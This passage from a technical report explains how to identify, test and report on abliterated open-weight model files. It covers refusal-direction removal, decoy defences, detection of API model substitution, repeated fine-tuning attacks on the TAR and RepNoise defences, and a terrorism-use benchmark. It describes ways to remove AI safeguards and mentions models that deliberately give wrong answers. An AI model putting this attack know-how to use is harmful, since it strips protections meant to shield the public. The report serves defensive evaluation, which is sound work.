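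The data confirmed only one of Fafuła's three main predictions as planned, the increase in optimism. The evidence covers one producer's edits, one task in Polish and one 18-week period. It includes no ordinary fine-tunes, which might shift a model's predictions just as much. Unusual optimism is therefore not a usable sign of abliteration. The experiment does show that a copy can differ from its parent on harmless tasks without anyone having intended it.

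Reduced precision is another possible cause of odd answers. Fafuła's earlier pilot study used 4-bit copies converted by different programs. Repeated predictions for the same share disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5 to 9% in the later 16-bit models. Fafuła attributes most of this to the rounding and to a more complicated prompt. The pilot also suggested that abliteration removed low-confidence answers, but in the clean comparison the abliterated Gemma 4 gave more of them. Comparing a 4-bit repack with a 16-bit parent could lead to the same kind of mistake, so both models should be at the same precision and preferably converted by the same program.

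### Checking whether answers are correct

An investigator could try to identify decoys by checking hazardous answers against the correct procedures. Scores for apparent quality can't replace this check, as the Fool's Gold results showed. *Strategic Dishonesty* points out that neither non-experts nor weaker language models can verify a chemical recipe from a leading model.

The check would also create a hazard, because an attacker with a list of verified answers would know which ones to trust. The list could be more useful than the model itself. This work belongs in organisations with authority to handle such material, qualified experts, secure storage and publication rules agreed beforehand. Other investigators would gain little from it, since even a confirmed error would not show whether anyone had introduced it deliberately.

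Harmless technical questions with known answers are safer. They can show whether a copy is less reliable than its parent at chemistry, programming or arithmetic, which is what most users need to know. They may also reveal decoy training that has spread beyond its intended subjects.

The drop of about 3 percentage points that Russinovich measured on laboratory protocols takes a large test to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 57% correct, the number of questions for each model is about

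7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

This assumes that the two models get different questions. Giving both the same questions reduces the number needed, often considerably. The investigator would still need an abliterated copy of the undefended original to separate the effect of decoys from that of abliteration. A good score doesn't rule out decoys, because some of Russinovich's defended models showed no such drop in score.

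A tester can also put a mathematics problem with a known answer inside a request that only sounds harmful. *Strategic Dishonesty* used such problems to confirm that models following an instruction to deceive gave wrong answers. It is unclear whether decoy training would affect a model's answers to mathematics problems, because Russinovich's training examples were chemical and biological procedures.

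### Models available only through an API

When a model is available only through an API, a service that runs the model and returns its replies, customers can't be sure which model they are testing. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints (individual models on offer) from unofficial resellers and found frequent mismatches with the advertised models. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 behaved more like GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

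*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap test for such substitutions. The tester repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. Suppose the genuine model picks red 600 times in 1,000 and the suspect service picks it 20 times in 50. A chi-squared test, which compares such counts, puts the probability of a difference at least this large at about 0.005 if both are the same model. The method combines the results of five questions so that one clear difference can outweigh several inconclusive results. If the other four questions each gave 0.5, the combined value would be about 0.025, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

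Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and detected nearly all of them with 250 requests each, which cost less than five US cents in the four cases they priced. However, the test also raised alarms when the service ran the right model with different settings. For some models, even a neutral system prompt or a small change in temperature was enough. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) states that text alone can't prove which component changed or whether the change was intentional.

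For open-weight models, the investigator can make a closer comparison by running a genuine copy locally. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 everyday prompts once to the service and 100 times to the local copy. They score every reply by how likely its words are under the local copy, then rank the service's reply among the local replies to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly, with about 10 of the service's 100 replies in the top tenth, whereas 30 there would mean that the service differs from the local copy in some way.

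With this test, Zhu and colleagues detected hidden system prompts designed to disable refusal 86 to 90% of the time, averaged over services that used the prompt for anywhere from none to all of their replies. The test also detected models fine-tuned on harmful answers. It almost never detected 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, which suggests that a customer would not notice this degree of compression either.

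Neither study included an abliterated model among the substitutes. Abliteration changes most everyday answers very little, so these tests might need many more requests to detect it. Requests that the official model refuses would reveal the difference faster, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model, or mix the genuine model's replies with the substitute's. An investigator who suspects a particular abliterated build can run it locally as a second reference. If the service's replies match that build and not the official release, that is fairly good evidence of substitution.

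Refusals from an API may come from a safety filter rather than the model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, filters blocked about 2% of requests before the model could reply. The investigator should record blocked requests separately, because the same weights might answer them when run elsewhere.

A provider can also replace a model partway through a study. If the API returns token probabilities, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect many such changes by sending a one-token prompt at intervals and comparing the probabilities for a one-token reply. Running this check before and after a refusal test helps confirm that all the replies came from the same model.

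## Using checkpoints of uncertain origin in research and defence

A researcher comparing defences, a company preparing to publish a model and an analyst writing up an attack might all download "ModelX-abliterated". The researcher wants to know whether a defence caused a result. The company wants to know what someone could get out of its own file, and the analyst wants to know what one particular copy did. Each should decide which of the four states the task calls for before choosing a file.

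### Which state a task needs

A study of a defence needs four checkpoints. The undefended release and its abliterated rebuild show what the attack does without a defence, and the defended release and its attacked version show what the defence changes.

A company assessing a planned release needs the attacked version of that exact release. Someone assessing what criminals can download today needs the abliterated rebuilds already in circulation. The undefended original with its refusals removed is best for measuring a model's knowledge, because decoy answers would lead to an underestimate. Investigators writing an incident report need to record the state of the file that the suspect used, but may be unable to determine it.

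The usual mistake is to use whichever abliterated file is easiest to find. Developers rarely provide a better one. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models thoroughly test what their models can do without safeguards. Community builds, however, appear within days of the release of essentially every popular model, according to Russinovich.

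A public rebuild of an undefended ModelX is good evidence of what people can already do with ModelX, but not of how a defended version behaves, even one with the same name and size. Concluding from tests of the rebuild that the defence failed would be a mistake, because the rebuild never had the defence. The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. An assessor who unknowingly tests an attacked model that gives decoy answers may conclude that the original lacks hazardous knowledge, and approve the release of an undefended version.

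### What a few mislabelled files do to an average

Suppose a team collects ten abliterated checkpoints whose names say that the parent had the DDO defence. Two of them are really rebuilds of the ordinary, undefended model. Assume that attacks succeed 1.8% of the time on the defended model and 85% on the undefended one, as in the standard test of DDO on Llama-3-8B. The team's average is

0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 85% = 18.4%

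The defence now looks ten times weaker than it is. A rival defence with a true rate of 10% would appear to beat it.

The same mistake does less harm in the control group. If two of ten "undefended" models were really defended, the group's average would fall from 85% to 68%, which still looks undefended. A few mislabelled files distort a small rate much more than a large one, so when the defence preserves refusal, the group labelled "defended" needs more careful checking.

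Correcting the average afterwards is hard because the result depends on the share of files that are mislabelled. If a fifth are mislabelled, an average of 18.4% corresponds to a true rate of 1.8%. If a tenth are, the true rate is (18.4 − 8.5)/0.9, or about 11%.

Publishing the result for each checkpoint helps more than publishing only the average. Eight files near 2% and two near 85% would suggest a labelling error, whereas an average of 18% looks like a mediocre defence. The two odd files might also be defended models on which the attack worked, so the team would need to check their parent models before removing them.

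### Attacking the exact file

An evaluator should recompute the refusal direction from the defended file before removing it, because training a defence can move that direction. Suppose the new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the old one. Removing the old direction would leave √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of the refusal signal. The model would keep refusing, and the evaluator might credit the defence when the attack had simply removed the wrong direction.

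Russinovich attacked each defended checkpoint separately and decided whether the attack had worked before looking at how many answers were wrong. For models with an optional reasoning mode, the attack had to work with reasoning both on and off. When an attack failed, Russinovich ran a stronger search and did not count the failure as evidence for the defence.

That last rule suits a defence under which the model is expected to stop refusing. If the defence is meant to preserve refusals, continued refusal is the intended result, so the evaluator needs other evidence that the attack was competent. The simplest test is to run the attack on the undefended original, where it may also fail. Agnihotri and colleagues' edit, for example, removed no refusals from an undefended Qwen3.

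One run of an attack may also be too few. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two defences against harmful fine-tuning, using the checkpoints the defences' developers had released. Representation Noising (RepNoise) pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. TAR, in the version tested, is meant to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology and keep the model from relearning it.

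For RepNoise, the researchers kept the original code, settings and data, but shuffled the order of the training examples and ran each attack five times. The original results fell within the range of these runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was about as bad as for the undefended Llama-2 model.

TAR gave a similar result. Before any attack, its released checkpoint scored near 25% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the score expected from guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

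An attacker can try several times and keep the best result, so one failed attack is weak evidence of safety. If an attack works in one run out of three, a single test has a 67% chance of missing it. With five independent runs, the chance of missing it every time falls to (2/3)⁵, or 13%.

Averages can hide the same weakness. TAR's developers averaged their results over 28 attacks, mostly variations on one method. Only two used low-rank adapters, and those two largely broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, which makes the defence look successful, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked.

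Qi and colleagues also found problems unrelated to the attacks' strength. In RepNoise's original evaluation, 75.3% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. Both defences seemed to have removed harmful knowledge, yet further training on unrelated, harmless material brought much of it back. A low score on a knowledge test is therefore poor evidence that a model no longer contains harmful knowledge.

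They compare a sound claim to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe withstood an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an hour-long attack or other tools. A model publisher could likewise report the attacks it tried, the number of runs and the worst result.

### Controls and a common protocol

A matched control is an undefended copy of the same model that goes through the same attack and test. In Russinovich's results, for example, the defence added about twice as many fatally flawed answers on Qwen3.5-122B as on gpt-oss-20b. The defended gpt-oss-20b still gave more of these answers after the attack than the defended Qwen, because the undefended gpt-oss-20b was already wrong much more often than the undefended Qwen.

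Researchers can also use controls to separate a defence's effect from damage done by the attack. In another test, Russinovich removed refusals from defended and undefended versions of Qwen3-14B by further training instead of abliteration. After this training, 53% to 65% of the defended model's answers had fatal flaws, compared with 7% to 8% of the undefended model's, so the training itself had not caused most of the errors.

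A public abliterated build can serve as a control if its parent and edit are known. Russinovich examined the weights and behaviour of such builds, or reproduced them, before training any defence. A build chosen by name alone might come from a different version of the parent or include additional fine-tuning, and either would make the comparison unfair.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest standard comparison of resistance to tampering. It applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models and searched for the most harmful settings for each pair of model and attack, usually over 40 trials. It scored the attacked models with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

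Without a limit on capability loss, a badly damaged model can look dangerous. In a search for only the highest harm score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make its help useful.

All 21 models were vulnerable to at least one attack, with worst-case harm scores above 0.74. They included five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights released by the defences' developers. One of these, CRL, scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

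Hossain and colleagues also retrained seven defences on three models, using each defence's published settings. Most made little difference against malicious attacks. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Testing a released checkpoint shows how well that one file resists attack, which is what a person holding it needs to know. Retraining a defence shows whether the method works when someone else applies it, and makes comparisons fairer because every defence starts from the same models. Brugere and colleagues chose retraining for INSEP's comparison, with three runs per model and no published checkpoints.

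Retraining also has a weakness, because default settings may not suit a new model. In *TamperBench*, tuning Booster's settings cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack. Under the full-strength attack, no version of Booster or TAR in that experiment, tuned or untuned, scored below 0.82. A fair report should therefore give both the attack's strength and the defence's settings.

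Eight of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* retrain the model, and the ninth disturbs its internal representations while it runs. *TamperBench* is therefore strong evidence that these defences don't withstand retraining, but it doesn't show how they would fare against abliteration, which it didn't test. Kuo and colleagues found that defences against retraining can fail against abliteration.

### What the terrorism benchmark tested

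Some tests deliberately use community builds to show the worst case. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026), from the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports a benchmark that put almost 2,500 prompts about terrorist uses to 27 models, including two abliterated ones. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help that a web search would not easily find.

The two abliterated builds complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Third parties had made them from open-weight models and put them on public hosting sites. The announcement does not name the builds or the original models, so outsiders can't check the edits or repeat the test on the same files.

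No major developer is known to have shipped a defence against abliteration, so both checkpoints were very probably rebuilds of undefended releases. In this test, these builds complied with nearly everything in the form people can download. The compliance rates don't show how often the answers were correct, or how a defended model would behave after the same edit.

The difference between 89% and 100% is also hard to interpret. If the prompts were divided evenly, each model answered about 90, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. One producer may have edited its model less completely, or the parent models may have differed. Publishing each build's result beside its official parent's would help distinguish these explanations.

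Two unabliterated Mistral models ranked at the bottom with the abliterated builds. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that an older Mistral chat model scored 0.64 for harm before any tampering. An incident team therefore can't conclude that someone edited a model just because it readily answers dangerous questions.

In 15% of the benchmark's responses, the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. Testers who check only the first sentence would count these as refusals, raising the measured refusal rate from 57% to as much as 72%. Cutting replies short limits how much hazardous text testers collect, but they should let a sample run longer to see how often the model refuses and then complies.

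Tech Against Terrorism calls the results a conservative floor because the pilot used single questions in English and covered 26 of 151 use cases. Rewording a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, so two studies that word their requests differently could report very different compliance rates for the same file.

### Why defenders should not count on decoys

No developer is currently known to have released a model trained to give decoy answers, so a police force or security team has little reason to assume that a suspect's copy of "ModelX-abliterated" gave false instructions.

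Suppose one abliterated copy in 200 did contain decoys, that 80% of its answers failed, and that 20% of answers from ordinary rebuilds failed. The average failure rate across all copies would be

0.995 × 20% + 0.005 × 80% = 20.3%

The decoys would raise it by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to change how a defender should treat an unknown copy.

Wrong answers from the copy don't justify relaxing either precaution, because ordinary rebuilds also make serious mistakes and even a model with decoys gives some correct answers.

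Defenders should assess an incident as if the model could give correct help, unless they have specific evidence about the answers it gave. If a suspect followed the model's instructions, a qualified expert should examine those instructions and any materials, because the model's name and supposed defence aren't enough to determine whether the plan would have worked.

### Security teams that need correct answers

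A malware analyst might ask a model what a captured program does, which files it changes and which server it contacts. A refusal delays the analyst by a few minutes, but a confident wrong answer could leave an infected computer in use.

A team should start by counting how often the official release refuses the team's real questions. Explaining an attack is a different task from writing one, and the official model may be adequate. If it isn't, the team can use somebody else's uncensored build or fine-tune an existing model. SC Media reports that some security firms prefer fine-tuning. A team that fine-tunes a model itself at least knows which parent it used and what it changed, while it would have to reconstruct both for somebody else's build.

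Neither choice guarantees correct answers. The team can test the candidate and the official parent on malware samples that its analysts have already explained. If the candidate makes no serious error on 50 samples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, by the same calculation as for refusals. The samples should resemble the team's daily work, since a model that explains simple scripts well may fail on heavily disguised programs.

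Asking the model to check its own answers is not a reliable way to find errors. When Russinovich had the attacked Qwen3-14B audit its answers, it flagged correct and false values alike. Acting on the audit spoiled correct values nearly as often as it repaired false ones. Choosing the answer that agreed best with three others was no better than picking one at random. These tests covered chemical and biological procedures, and the model had been trained to give decoys, so ordinary mistakes about malware might be easier to catch.

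The captured program is a better source than a model's answer about it. If a server appears in the model's answer, the analyst can look for its address in the code or watch the program's network traffic on an isolated machine. The analyst then uses the answer only to decide where to look, so an error wastes time but doesn't reach the final report.

If nobody can check a model's answers independently, the team needs a model whose lineage it can establish. A decoy defence aimed at chemistry could affect answers in other subjects, since the wrong answers in Russinovich's Qwen3-14B spread to other harmful tasks. The risk is small today, but a team that plans to keep using new abliterated builds should check the documentation for each parent model.

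### From evidence to a verdict

An investigator can combine the earlier checks into a verdict on the file. "Undetermined" is an acceptable result, and often the correct one.

| Evidence | Verdict | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| All files match the publisher's signed hashes; the publisher says nothing about a defence | Unedited release; probably undefended, but undetermined | Ask the publisher |
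| All files match; the signed statement declares a defence | Defended release, on the publisher's word | Look for outside tests of the same files |
| Weights and refusals both show the edit against a trusted parent that predates these defences | Abliterated rebuild | Check for added fine-tuning |
| Weights and refusals both show the edit; the parent's publisher declares a defence | Attacked defended model | Find out whether the defence preserves refusal or gives decoys |
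| Weights and refusals both show the edit; the parent's publisher says nothing | Abliterated; defence in the parent undetermined | Look for the parent's date and documentation |
| The weight comparison suggests the edit, but the model still refuses | Undetermined | Repeat the refusal test with the parent's template |
| The model complies, but its parent is unknown | Undetermined | Search for a parent by comparing weights |
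| Only the name or model card is available | Undetermined | Obtain the files |

Concluding that a model has been abliterated requires evidence from both its weights and its behaviour, because either can mislead. Hurtado's audit, for instance, wrongly flagged about one in seven benign models. If the weights differ but the model still refuses, the edit may have failed, a defence may have withstood it, or the defence may have caused the difference.

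A declared defence establishes less than its row might suggest. The publisher's signature connects the claim to the files, but Kuo and colleagues' results show that a true claim can apply narrowly. Anyone relying on the defence should ask whether the publisher tested it against abliteration, and how many attempts it made.

Undetermined files can still be useful, but a study should report confirmed abliterated rebuilds as its main result and undetermined files separately. Suppose 12 confirmed rebuilds have an average compliance rate of 90%, and 8 undetermined files average 60%. Pooling all 20 gives 78%, which is not the rate for any known kind of model. In an incident report, a writer can label a file "edited copy of ModelX, defence in parent undetermined" and still describe exactly what it did.

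### A record to keep

Whoever tests a checkpoint should record enough for someone else to find the same file and repeat the test. A record for an invented repack might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Repository | converter/ModelX-abliterated-GGUF, and the name of the file tested |
| Commit | The full commit ID |
| Hash | SHA-256 of every file, including configuration files |
| Parent | vendor/ModelX, its commit ID, and how the investigator identified it |
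| Precision | 4-bit, with the conversion program and version if known |
| Template | The chat template and system prompt used, and whether they came with the file |
| Date | When the investigator downloaded and tested the file |
| Attestations | Uploader: says the model is abliterated. Vendor: signed the hashes of ModelX. Investigator: compared the weights and tested refusals |
| Verdict | Abliterated; defence in the parent undetermined |

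The commit and template matter because small differences can change a result. TAR's developers released two versions of their biology checkpoint, whose names differ only by "-v2". Qi and colleagues found that the first scored near 25% on the hazardous biology test in the standard format, but more than 45% when they added the official chat template and read the full answers. The second version did not show this jump, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. A reader who found only "Llama-3 with TAR" in a record would not know which of these results to expect.

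The attestations should stay separate because each person can vouch for only part of the history. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm. If the uploader's claim about the parent model later proves false, separate attestations let a reader see which conclusions relied on it and which came from the investigator's own tests.

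The investigator should also keep the files wherever law and policy allow, because repositories disappear and a hash can only verify a copy that still exists.
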